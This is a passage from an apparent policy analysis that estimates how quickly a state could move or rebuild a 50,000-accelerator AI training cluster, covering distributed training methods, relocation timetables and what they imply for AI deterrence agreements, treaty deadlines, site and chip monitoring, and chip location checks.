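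In the original method, a slow or broken site holds up all the others at the next exchange, as *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* points out. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that removes most of this waiting. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, and a site that fell behind catches up later. In simulations of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight separate groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that could continue with fewer chips.

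Sites can join a training run that has already started, which could matter a great deal after a move. In one experiment, the team began with four groups and ran sixteen for part of the time, which shortened training by 38 percent without lowering the model's scores. A state could start training at the first site it finished and add the other nine as crews completed them. The team also mixed two generations of Google's TPUs in one run, so a state might be able to combine old H100s with newer chips.

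*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could on the same links. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism. The experiments used on the order of 1,000 real chips, and results for larger numbers of chips come from simulation.

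Researchers disagree about how much this harms the model. Douillard, Rush and colleagues matched the benchmark scores of conventional training when they used eight groups to train models of up to 9 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier measurements in which going from one group to eight was as bad as losing a third of the computing power. Extrapolating from those figures suggests that ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much computing for the same result. Both findings could be right, since benchmark scores vary between runs and could hide a moderate loss. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also describes poorer merging as a drawback of the method. It seems reasonable to plan for needing between zero and 60 percent more computing.

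The public runs are also far smaller than frontier training. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on volunteers' machines. The machines worked for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for 7 minutes, so they were idle 16 percent of the time. Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience followed in 2025, and by that December Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model. The largest completed runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest frontier models. These runs relied on slow networks and unreliable machines, so a state with ten proper data centers should do better, but nobody has publicly shown that DiLoCo works with a trillion parameters.

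### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, is easier to divide. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and the machines that do this don't need the latest parameters. Epoch AI writes that they can often be two to five updates behind. In INTELLECT-2, which spread this work over more than 800 groups of machines, producing the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model.

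At that ratio, 10,000 of 50,000 accelerators would update the model and 40,000 would produce attempts. The 10,000 would still have to work closely together, but their site could be a fifth as large. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each is 8 terabits, which takes 80 seconds to send to another site at 100 gigabits per second. Sending the text back takes far less bandwidth. If each of the 40,000 accelerators wrote 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, they would produce a total of 1.3 gigabits per second.

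Inference needs almost no communication between sites. Each site holds its own copy of the model and answers its own requests, so it can start work as soon as its first racks pass their tests. The same is true of small experiments and generating artificial text for later training. Epoch AI expects these tasks and reinforcement learning to take up much of the computing in future large clusters, so dividing those clusters would be less of a drawback than it is for pretraining alone.

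### Extra fiber, people and spare parts

Synchronous training across ten sites depends on getting fiber between them. If dark fiber is already in place, crews mainly have to install equipment at the ends and check the amplifiers, which are needed roughly every 80 km. A ring of ten sites with one full pair of fibers per link would need 1,280 long-distance optical modules, compared with the 300,000 ordinary ones in a GB300 cluster. Two to six weeks for this work seems plausible if the modules are in stock.

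Laying new cable takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that burying it costs about $53,000 per kilometer, so a 1,000 km ring would cost $53 million, a small fraction of the price of the accelerators. If each crew buried a kilometer a day, 20 crews would need 50 days, plus any time needed to cross rivers and railways and get landowners' permission. A state that used DiLoCo could rent ordinary connections instead.

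Dividing the cluster hardly changes the total number of racks to connect, but it makes skilled people harder to share. Keeping one network engineer on duty around the clock takes about four people, so doing this at ten sites takes about 40. The owner also needs ten sets of pumps and test equipment, unless it equips the sites one at a time.

Dividing the accelerators among smaller sites also requires more spare parts. If the whole cluster loses an average of 100 compute trays between deliveries, a single site would need about 124 spares to have a 99 percent chance of not running out. With ten sites, each would lose an average of ten trays and need 18 spares for the same chance, or 180 in total. Trucks could move spares between nearby sites, with a delay of a few hours.

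Each site also needs its own commissioning. If each of ten sites has a 90 percent chance of being ready by a certain date, there is only a 35 percent chance that all ten will be. But there is a 99 percent chance that at least seven will be ready, and they could start work without the others. These figures hold only if delays are independent, and a shortage of chillers or pipefitters could delay every site at once. Smaller sites do save some cabling, because a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only two layers of switches instead of three.

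### Which work resumes sooner

| Work | What crosses between sites | Link speed for a trillion-parameter model | Cost of dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | requests and answers | ordinary internet connection | almost none |
| Reinforcement learning | new parameters and text | about 100 gigabits per second | probably small |
| Pretraining with DiLoCo | one update every 100 steps | about 16 gigabits per second | 0–60% more computing |
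| Synchronous pretraining | one gradient every step | 10–50 terabits per second | under 4% in NVIDIA's two-site test, probably more with ten |

Inference would almost certainly resume sooner at ten small sites than at one large site that still needed power or cooling. Reinforcement learning probably would too, as long as one of the small sites could hold the accelerators that update the model. If a large site already had power and cooling, dividing the cluster would bring little benefit to either.

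For pretraining, dividing the cluster makes sense only if the earlier start outweighs the slower training. A run that takes 90 days on a single site would take 94 at 96 percent of the speed, so the divided cluster would finish sooner if it started more than four days earlier. With DiLoCo at the pessimistic end of the range, the same run would take 144 days, and the divided cluster would have to start at least 54 days earlier. At that speed, avoiding a year's wait for a new grid connection would easily justify dividing the cluster, but avoiding a month's wait for crews to finish installing the cooling in one large building would not.

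## Timetables for 50,000 accelerators

The middle estimate for moving 50,000 GB300s and getting the whole cluster training again is 22 days at a prepared site and 95 days at a powered shell. Containers in stock would take about 27 days if their pads were ready. With nothing ready or ordered, the job would take more than 15 months. Handling the racks takes about the same time in every case that involves moving them, so nearly all of the difference comes from the site.

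### A formula for the finishing date

A simple formula gives the approximate time from the decision to move until the cluster is training:

total time ≈ later of (site ready, first rack delivered) + racks ÷ slowest daily rate + whole-cluster testing

The first term is the later of two dates because crews can't install anything until they have both a site and some racks. Bontigui and colleagues use a similar rule for commercial projects, where a data center goes live when the building is ready, power is available or the GPUs are delivered, whichever comes last.

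The second term covers removal, trucking and installation, which crews repeat for every rack. They can do these steps at the same time on different racks, so the term depends only on the slowest step. The last term is the time from when crews place the last rack until all the accelerators can work on one training run.

A move of ten racks shows how much time overlapping the steps can save. Suppose one crew removes two racks a day, the drive takes a day, a second crew installs two racks a day, and the final test takes two days. If each step starts only after the previous one finishes, the move takes 5 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 13 days. If a truck leaves every evening, the first racks arrive after two days and the move takes 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 days. With this overlap, doubling the removal crew's speed alone would save no time, doubling the installation crew's speed alone would save half a day, and doubling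 both would save two and a half days.

Moving 50,000 GB300s means moving 695 racks. A crew that empties the old site in five days removes 139 racks a day, and 21 trucks can carry about 180 a day over 1,000 km. If the installation crew manages 70 a day, installation is the slowest step and takes ten days. The first rack arrives on day 2 and testing adds ten days at the end, so the move takes 22 days in total, compared with 26 if every step were done in sequence.

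### Inputs and results

The low values in the next table assume that every step goes well, and the high values assume that every step goes badly. Real moves would probably fall in between, since some steps may go well and others badly.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered shell ready | day 30 | day 75 | day 300 | estimates; high value from commercial projects |
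| New site ready, with nothing ordered | day 120 | day 450 | day 900 | assumption; middle and high values from commercial projects |
| First rack or container delivered | day 1 | day 2 | day 4 | estimate |
| Racks installed per day | 100 | 70 | 20 | assumptions; high value from Colossus |
| Days from placing a rack to useful work | 3 | 4 | 7 | estimates; high value is an assumption |
| Days from placing the last rack to training on the whole cluster | 7 | 10 | 14 | estimate |
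| Containers placed and connected per day | 20 | 10 | 4 | assumption |
| Days from placing a container to useful work | 6 | 8 | 21 | estimates; high value is 1.5 times Nvidia's claim |
| Days from placing the last container to training on the whole cluster | 11 | 15 | 35 | assumption |

Capacity comes back in stages. At 10 and 50 percent, that share of the accelerators has passed its tests and is doing useful work, such as inference or smaller training runs, in separate halls. At 100 percent, all 50,000 accelerators can train one model. The dates for 10 and 50 percent come from the formula, using 10 or 50 percent of the racks instead of the total, and the shorter tests for a rack and its hall instead of the whole-cluster tests.

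An accelerator-day is one accelerator working for one day. The loss figures assume the cluster is idle until the 10 percent date, one-tenth working until the 50 percent date, and half working until the end. This slightly overstates the loss, but the operators also have to take halls out of use again for the final tests. The figures also assume the old cluster stops on day 0.

| Case (low / middle / high) | Days to 10% | Days to 50% | Days to 100% | Accelerator-days lost, millions |
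|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks moved to a prepared site | 5 / 7 / 14 | 7 / 11 / 28 | 15 / 22 / 53 | 0.5 / 0.8 / 2.0 |
| Racks moved to a powered shell | 34 / 80 / 310 | 36 / 84 / 324 | 44 / 95 / 349 | 2.0 / 4.5 / 17 |
| Containers in stock, pads ready | 8 / 11 / 28 | 10 / 15 / 38 | 17 / 27 / 64 | 0.7 / 1.0 / 2.5 |
| Nothing ready or ordered | 124 / 455 / 910 | 126 / 459 / 924 | 134 / 470 / 949 | 6.5 / 23 / 47 |

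### Racks moved to a prepared site

The critical path consists of the first delivery, rack installation and the whole-cluster tests. Removal and trucking have time to spare. The owner has already bought a second set of switches and laid the fiber, so the crew only has to plug in the racks.

Installation speed is the weakest part of this estimate. Seventy racks a day is about three times xAI's pace at Colossus, and 100 a day is four to five times that pace. The Colossus pace is the only measured rate for a cluster this large, and it gives the high value of 53 days.

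Some work could resume much earlier. In the middle case, 5,000 accelerators would be running after a week and 25,000 after 11 days. The outage would be about half as long for an owner that mainly wanted to run finished models as for one that needed the whole cluster for pretraining.

A cluster of 50,000 H100s would take only about a day longer, because it has about 780 racks instead of 695.

### Racks moved to a powered shell

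In the middle case, the site is ready when crews finish installing and cleaning the liquid-cooling pipes, which takes about two and a half months. Electricians and network crews work at the same time. The low estimate of about a month applies to an older data hall whose air conditioning can handle the heat. Crews there could use cooling cabinets instead of new pipes, so the electrical work would finish last.

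Commercial projects take much longer. Bontigui and colleagues allow 7 to 11 months for the mechanical and electrical work in a conventional 50 MW hall, then 3 to 8 months for commissioning. Adding the low ends of those ranges gives the high value of 300 days. They also estimate that factory-built power rooms cut the mechanical and electrical work to about 2.5 months, from 5.5 when crews assemble everything on site. The 2.5-month estimate is close to the middle value, but it doesn't include commissioning.

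A state could skip many of the commissioning tests, especially those of backup systems it had left out. It could also test the first equipment while the rest was still arriving. According to Bontigui and colleagues, only the last test, in which everything runs together, has to wait for all the equipment.

The owner can shorten the outage from 95 days to 22 by keeping the old cluster running until the new site is almost ready. The move still takes 95 days from the decision, but the loss falls from 4.5 million accelerator-days to 0.8 million. An owner that expected an attack on the old site might instead empty it on the first day and store the racks in a warehouse. Bontigui and colleagues put the depreciation on idle GPUs at about $500,000 per megawatt per month, or about $50 million a month for a cluster with 100 MW of computing equipment. Each month's depreciation is a little over 1 percent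 of the cluster's price, so a state could easily afford to wait a few months.

The formula overestimates the time needed when a site opens in phases, because it uses a single date for site readiness. A large site has many halls, which can start at different times. At Meta, each hall has its own three main switchboards, according to Ardestani and colleagues. Suppose the powered shell has twelve halls, with the first ready on day 31 and another every four days until day 75. Each hall holds 58 racks, which a crew installing 70 racks a day can finish in less than a day.

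| | All halls open on day 75 | One hall opens every four days from day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of capacity | day 80 | day 39 |
| 50% of capacity | day 84 | day 56 |
| 100% of capacity | day 95 | day 86 |

Opening the halls in phases brings the halfway point forward by four weeks but the finish by only nine days, because the last hall still opens on day 75 and the operators can't test the whole cluster without it. Phasing could also let the old site keep some racks running until their new hall was ready.

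The formula can also give a date that is too early if one shared part is late. For example, if the top layer of switches hasn't arrived, every hall may work on its own, but the cluster can't train a model as a whole. The 10 and 50 percent dates would then be right, but the 100 percent date would be too early.

### Containers in stock, with pads ready

The critical path is connecting the containers, joining them into one network and testing the whole cluster. Four cranes could place about 32 containers a day, so they aren't the constraint. Anchoring a container, connecting it and filling its coolant loop takes about six days, so finishing ten a day would require 60 crews working at once. NVIDIA leaves manufacturing and deployment to its partners, so the pace at a DSX POD site would depend on how many trained crews those companies could send.

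Containers should take about five days longer than loose racks at a prepared site, because the halls there already have clean, working coolant loops, while a crew has to fill and test each container's loop after delivery. Factory testing saves some time, but probably not enough to make up for this. The high estimate of 64 days allows for crews' inexperience with linking 100 such containers into one cluster.

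The main advantage of containers is that the old cluster can keep running the whole time, in which case the owner loses no accelerator-days. The owner gets a second cluster 27 days after the decision, or a replacement if someone destroys the first.

An owner who only wants to match the old cluster's computing power needs fewer than 100 containers. If a GB300 counts the same as a GB200, 50,000 of them equal 120,000 H100-equivalents. Between 27 and 57 DSX PODs could supply that, depending on how much faster Rubin chips are in real training. At ten a day, the job would take 20 to 23 days, only four to seven days less than with 100 containers, because delivery and testing take just as long for fewer containers.

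### Nothing ready or ordered

With no site prepared, the timetable depends on whichever of the building, the power equipment and the cooling is ready last. The building is often the easiest part. Bontigui and colleagues report that Crusoe's builders enclosed each hall at Abilene in under eight weeks. But a hall can't operate without power and cooling, so in its records of large AI sites, Epoch AI postpones the estimated opening date until there is evidence of both.

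The middle value of 450 days is the midpoint of the 12 to 18 months that Bontigui and colleagues estimate for a fully modular build. It assumes that a government waives permits, which would otherwise add 12 to 13 months. The high value of about 30 months is the low end of their range for a conventional project with permits. The project could take longer if the site had to wait for a new grid connection.

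The low value is based on xAI, which spent about 60 days on the Colossus building before the first rack arrived, but may already have had equipment on order. Doubling that to 120 days is a guess. The total of 134 days is close to the 122 days xAI took for twice as many GPUs, though xAI didn't have to move a working cluster. At Colossus 2, about 226 days passed between the purchase of an empty warehouse and the start of the first 110,000 GB200s. This may be the best precedent for a rich and determined owner, and it falls between the low and middle values.

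Berg and Ho (2025) write in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the industry would usually consider 16 months a very impressive construction time for a project like Colossus. The middle estimate of 470 days is almost the same. They also argue that a US government project could build clusters much faster than even the most aggressive past examples, but that power plants would be harder to speed up.

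They still don't expect electricity to be the main obstacle. Their hypothetical project uses 7.4 GW, about 60 times as much as 50,000 GB300s need. They think the government could supply it by the end of 2027 from gas plants that companies had already planned, or by requisitioning power from existing plants. Finding 120 MW this way should be far easier. But their project had more than two years to get its power, so their argument is weak evidence that a state could be ready in four months.

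### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the middle case for a prepared site and changes one thing in each row.

| Change | Days until the whole cluster is training |
|---|---|
| No change | 22 |
| Removal crew doubled | 22 |
| Installation crew halved, to 35 racks a day | 32 |
| Installation crew doubled, to 140 racks a day | 17 |
| Installation crew quadrupled | 17 |
| 5 trucks instead of 21 | 28 |
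| Site ready a week after the first rack arrives | 29 |
| No switches or fiber installed in advance | 36–50 |
| Half of full-load tests fail | 25 |
| Four in five full-load tests fail | 34 |

More movers at the old site would not speed up the move, because the removal crew already takes out racks twice as fast as the installers can install them. By the time the old site is empty, about 350 racks are waiting at the new one. They need dry storage, which must be heated in cold weather if the racks still contain coolant. A removal crew with about 40 people on duty around the clock and nine trucks could keep up with the installers. A larger crew would help only if the owner had another reason to empty the old site quickly.

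Doubling the installation crew saves five days, but doubling it again saves no more time because the installers would be waiting for racks. Speeding up everything fourfold would cut the total to about 14 days. Even if installation took no time, the first delivery would still take two days and the tests ten.

Floor space may also limit the size of the crew before the number of racks does. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a 50 MW hall has about 300 tradespeople at its busiest, so a site for 50,000 GB300s might have room for about 600. Beyond that, workers would mostly get in each other's way. This limit matters more at a powered shell, where the pipework and electrical work take tens of thousands of hours or more.

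A delay at the new site doesn't affect the total time until the first rack arrives, but each day of delay after that adds a day. Thirty extra pipefitters at the new site could therefore save more time than 300 extra movers at the old one.

Failed tests can easily cause longer delays than slow trucks. Suppose each full-load test takes three days, including repairs, and the cluster has the same chance of passing each time. The average number of attempts is then 1 divided by that chance. If the chance is 50 percent, the operators need two attempts on average, which takes three days more than passing the first time. If it is 20 percent, they need five, which takes 12 days more. The odds should improve with each attempt because technicians fix the faults they find, so the 12-day figure is probably pessimistic.

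Experience greatly affects these odds. Meta (2025) reports that it and its industry partners cut the rate of interruptions to its training jobs by a factor of about 50, but doesn't say how long this took. A moved cluster would already have most such improvements in its software, while new accelerators in containers might not.

### Ten thousand and 200,000 accelerators

Racks, truckloads and power grow in proportion to the cluster's size, but the time required doesn't have to, because a larger owner can hire more crews. The table again uses the middle case for a prepared site, and the testing times for the smaller and larger clusters are assumptions.

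| | 10,000 GB300s | 50,000 GB300s | 200,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 139 | 695 | 2,778 |
| Truckloads | 13 | 64 | 253 |
| Power, including cooling | 24 MW | 120 MW | 480 MW |
| Days of testing after the last rack | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Total days at 70 racks a day | 12 | 22 | 56 |
| Total days if the crews grow with the cluster | 20 | 22 | 26 |

With crews of the same size, the largest cluster would take two and a half times as long as the middle one. It would also lose nearly ten times as many accelerator-days, because it has four times as many accelerators and each waits longer on average. With four times as many crews, docks and trucks, it would take only four days longer than the middle cluster, but the crews would have to install 280 racks a day, more than ten times xAI's rate.

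The number of network links grows faster than the number of accelerators. Three layers of 64-port switches can connect at most 65,536 GB300s at full speed, so a cluster of 200,000 would need a fourth layer or a design with less capacity between halls. A full fourth layer would bring the total to about 800,000 links, more than five times as many as for 50,000 accelerators.

Larger clusters also break down more often. If a cluster of 50,000 accelerators stops about once an hour, a cluster of 200,000 would stop every 15 minutes. If each recovery took ten minutes, the smaller cluster would spend 86 percent of its time training and the larger one only 60 percent. To reach 90 percent, the larger cluster would have to recover in less than two minutes. The final tests could therefore take much longer than 14 days if the training software wasn't ready for a cluster of this size.

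Finding a site is probably the hardest part at this scale. A cluster of 200,000 GB300s would need more than three times the power of the five-building site where Meta runs 83,000 GB200s. For Prometheus, its one-gigawatt cluster, Meta is combining several of its ordinary buildings with weatherproof tents and nearby rented data centers. A cluster of 10,000 would fit in one Meta building with about 30 MW.

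### Published estimates of relocation time

Published estimates of how long it takes to move AI hardware are rare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes closest. It is a draft treaty that would give states 120 days to find, list and consolidate their clusters of AI chips. Governments could require owners to report any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Large data centers could stay in place under monitoring, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely.

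That is a different task from moving one large cluster. A group of 1,000 H100s fills only 16 racks, and moving it would take about ten days by the same formula if the host had space, power and cooling. Much of the 120 days would presumably go to finding and listing the chips. The proposal warns that consolidation could take longer because the host sites might need to build more capacity. The timetables for 50,000 accelerators likewise depend far more on the new site than on the move. A deadline of 120 days would be ample for a prepared site, just enough for a powered shell in the middle case, and too short if the host had to build from nothing.

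The other estimate is from the Twitter manager, who said that leaving Sacramento would take six to nine months. Most of that time must have been for work other than carrying out the racks.

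## What the times mean for agreements about exposed AI sites

The case for leaving AI sites exposed rests on an argument about deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made it in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), a paper on how states would react as a rival approached superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain). Its main claim, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarize it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, is that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. A superpower would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

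Under the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal, sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks or tampering with a model to destroying data centers. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains that the proposal includes building data centers in rural areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

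A threat to attack a data center relies on the hardware staying there. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses an earlier proposal to bomb rogue data centers. That proposal assumes that stopping a project would forestall smarter AI. An attack would achieve little if the project restarted in another building three weeks later.

### The objection from mobility

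Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training to other facilities. The timetables for moving 50,000 GB300s support this objection when a prepared site is available. In the middle estimate, the old building is empty after about five days, the first hall of about 4,000 accelerators is working after seven days, and all 50,000 can train together after 22 days.

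Mobility also makes mistakes more likely. If a cluster can be moved within a week, month-old intelligence about its location may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, fires missiles at it and risks nuclear war.

A state can move the racks by truck but not their power supply and cooling, so the new site needs about 120 MW and equipment to remove nearly as much heat. A state that had prepared nothing would need more than 15 months to get the site ready. A rival could threaten the new site too, so moving gains only the time the rival takes to find and reach it. The state would also lose several weeks of training by moving, even if no one attacked.

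This reply is convincing for a country with one or two large AI sites. It is much weaker for the United States or China, where cloud companies already run many large data centers and the government could order other users off them. It also gets weaker as chips improve, because two dozen containers of newer chips could match the computing power of 50,000 H100s.

A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that, because the hardware itself isn't guaranteed to be vulnerable, states that valued stability could agree to keep their computing power centralized, disclose where it is and leave it unprotected. The agreement would have to cover empty sites and spare containers as well as the clusters already running.

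### When the forbidden training run would finish

Breakout time includes the time needed to do the forbidden work as well as the time needed to move the accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit the number of calculations in a single training run. Those limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The strictest is 10²⁴ calculations, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵. Aguirre chose 10²⁷, as did Miotti and colleagues.

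The draft treaty assumes that an H100 in training performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, half its peak speed at 8-bit precision. The run times below are based on the assumption that a GB300 does the work of 2.4 H100s. For the two lower limits, the quickest option is to start in the first hall of about 4,000 GPUs instead of waiting for the whole cluster.

| Limit on one training run | Time on all 50,000 GB300s | Run finished, prepared site | Run finished, powered shell |
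|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | 2.3 hours | day 8 | day 81 |
| 10²⁵ calculations | 23 hours | day 19 | day 92 |
| 10²⁷ calculations | 96 days | day 118 | day 191 |

Under the strictest limit, the move takes up almost all of the breakout time. Under the loosest, a rival that missed the move would still have three months to notice the training. But a loose limit also allows much more capable models from the start, so it isn't safer. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they expect models of that size to be harmless with current methods, so a state that passed the limit on day 8 would probably still be some way from anything dangerous.

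People disagree about whether rivals could react within weeks. AI Frontiers questions whether spying and verification can keep up if a breakthrough takes only days. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the opposite argument that American AI will probably improve slowly enough for China to notice and respond. It adds that China might see the progress and still misjudge its consequences. If a state has to move its hardware before it can use a breakthrough, the move adds at least several days, however fast the software improves.

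Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may leave too little time, because it lets existing chips keep running. If states destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter breakout time to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely on monitoring to compensate.

### Watching sites and watching chips

One view is that the parties to an agreement should monitor large sites because they are few and slow to replace. This needs no cooperation from the chips' owners at first, since satellite images can show construction and cooling equipment. It also gives the longest warning when a state has to build. A state would need about 75 days to fit out a powered shell, and most of that work would happen before any racks left the old site.

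Scher and Thiergart argue for giving chips priority over sites. Developers can divide a training run among many small sites, and a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, too little to stand out. Scher and Thiergart think a state could afford to split 100,000 H100s among 20 such sites, even if that made training 30 percent more expensive. They add that work other than AI used more than 80 percent of data center electricity in 2024, so inspectors who visited every large site would spend most of their time at irrelevant buildings, including secret government ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so production is much easier to monitor.

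They still recommend monitoring both, and the timetables show why. The next table uses the middle estimates to show how much warning rivals would get before all 50,000 accelerators can train together. It assumes that the owner keeps the old cluster running until the new site can take its racks, and that rivals know which new site to watch.

| Route | Days from decision to training | Warning from daily checks on chips at the old site | Warning from watching the new site |
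|---|---|---|---|
| Racks moved to a prepared site | 22 | 21 days | 20 days |
| Racks moved to a powered shell | 95 | 21 days | up to 95 days |
| Containers in stock, pads ready | 27 | none | 25 days |
| Nothing ready or ordered | 470 | 21 days | up to 470 days |

If racks are moved, checking the chips at the old site gives about three weeks' warning, no matter how long the preparations took. Rivals can get a longer warning only by seeing the new site. If new accelerators are installed in containers instead, nothing leaves the old site, so rivals would have to track the accelerators from the factory or see the containers arrive.

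Nuclear arms control had a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that international inspectors at first concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and Baker found no known major failures under the strongest version. An AI agreement that allowed inspections only at exposed sites would repeat the original mistake.

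Chip tracking would also miss chips sold before it starts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced. A million chips would be enough for 20 clusters of 50,000, though nobody knows how many of them are in one place.

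### Deadlines in the draft treaty

The draft treaty is meant to bring existing chips under monitoring quickly. It sets a 120-day deadline for consolidating them, and an appendix sketches a schedule that starts with the largest clusters.

| Deadline | Clusters that authorities should have found |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | over 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | over 1,000 |
| Day 100 | over 100 |
| Year 2 | over 16 |

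The first deadline is early enough for large clusters. Inspectors would go to the big data centers on day 1, partly to stop anyone from removing chips, and a crew would need four to seven days to empty a site of 50,000 GB300s. The second deadline looks too late, because a similar crew could remove a cluster of 9,000 H100s, or about 140 racks, in a day or two. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged schedule gives states more chances to hide chips. They want governments to start monitoring all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect, which would largely solve this problem.

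After that, each state would update its register of chips at least every 90 days. These updates would help find discrepancies in the long run, but they are far too infrequent to catch a move, since a state with a prepared site could relocate a cluster four times between them. The treaty therefore depends on its other measures, such as cameras and resident inspectors, to detect a move in time.

### How small a site monitors can find

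Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites detect data centers reliably down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much less reliably below that. A cluster of 50,000 GB300s is about 12 times that threshold. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if a state deliberately concealed it.

The 10 MW figure is uncertain because it comes from a single open-source project, Joshua Clymer's software for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and that intelligence agencies may well do better.

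The same 10 MW will also support more computing power every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today would hold about 41,000 in three years. Parties to an agreement that relied on satellites would need to find ever smaller sites to keep its original margin.

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that a 12-meter container can hold 100 H100-equivalents with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Their figure comes from a 2018 Vertiv datasheet and is badly out of date for AI. Current and announced units hold roughly 1,000 to 4,500 H100-equivalents each, so 10,000 would fit in three to ten containers rather than 100.

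However, these units are also easier to spot. A DSX POD with its share of storage and cooling needs about 2.2 MW, more than 20 times as much as the container in the datasheet, and it releases its heat through outdoor equipment. The paper's conclusion that nothing outside distinguishes such a container therefore doesn't apply to current ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do mention newer factory-built designs of about 1 MW, but treat them as a different class of site. An agreement should set its limits in computing power and megawatts, because a limit on the number of containers could be ten times too loose within a few years.

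### Notice before racks move

The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, even within a country, and a technical body has to approve the transfer. A state that followed this rule and had a prepared site would reveal the move about 36 days before the cluster resumed training. If it ignored the rule, it would break the agreement as soon as its first truck left. Rivals would then know that the move was a violation and would have the remaining three weeks to decide how to respond.

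The rule would also prevent false alarms. When Meta emptied five data centers to make room for H100s, it moved thousands of racks, which from outside might have looked much like the start of a breakout. AI Frontiers gives a similar example, in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for an attempt to build superintelligence. Two weeks' notice and a visit from inspectors could settle such questions with little effort.

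The burden on operators should be small for new clusters, because companies like Meta plan installations 6 to 12 months ahead. Repairs are a bigger burden. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 50,000 GPUs would replace about 225 a year, or roughly one every working day. Exempting single trays would avoid most of the repair paperwork. A GB300 tray has four GPUs, equivalent to about 10 H100s, which is below the treaty's threshold of 16 for a monitored cluster. Inspectors would still need a running total to detect many small repairs adding up to a move.

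A gate check could enforce the rule without giving inspectors access to the machines. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile as they left certain factories, and could x-ray some of them. A GB300 cluster would fill 64 trucks, so a check at each gate could reveal a move on its first day. Operators would have to accept delivery delays and inspectors permanently stationed at their gates.

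### Location checks on chips

A chip can help prove where it is by answering messages from a server at a known location. Signals take time to travel, so a quick answer shows the chip can't be far away. According to Avellar and Grunewald, engineers have built an early version of this check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing one that it reportedly plans to introduce on Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 20 million chips, the server cost would be at most about 60 cents per chip each year.

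The checks work only while a chip is installed and connected, so they can't track it in a truck or warehouse. However, a missing response could mean the chip has been moved. A crew that emptied the site in five days would remove about 10,000 GB300s a day. A daily check would therefore raise an alarm before more than a fifth of the cluster was gone, while a weekly one might come after the building was empty. The agreement would need a rule for power cuts and maintenance, such as an inspection within 24 hours whenever more than 5 percent of a site's chips stopped responding. Operators would pay for these inspections and for connecting their machines to an outside system.

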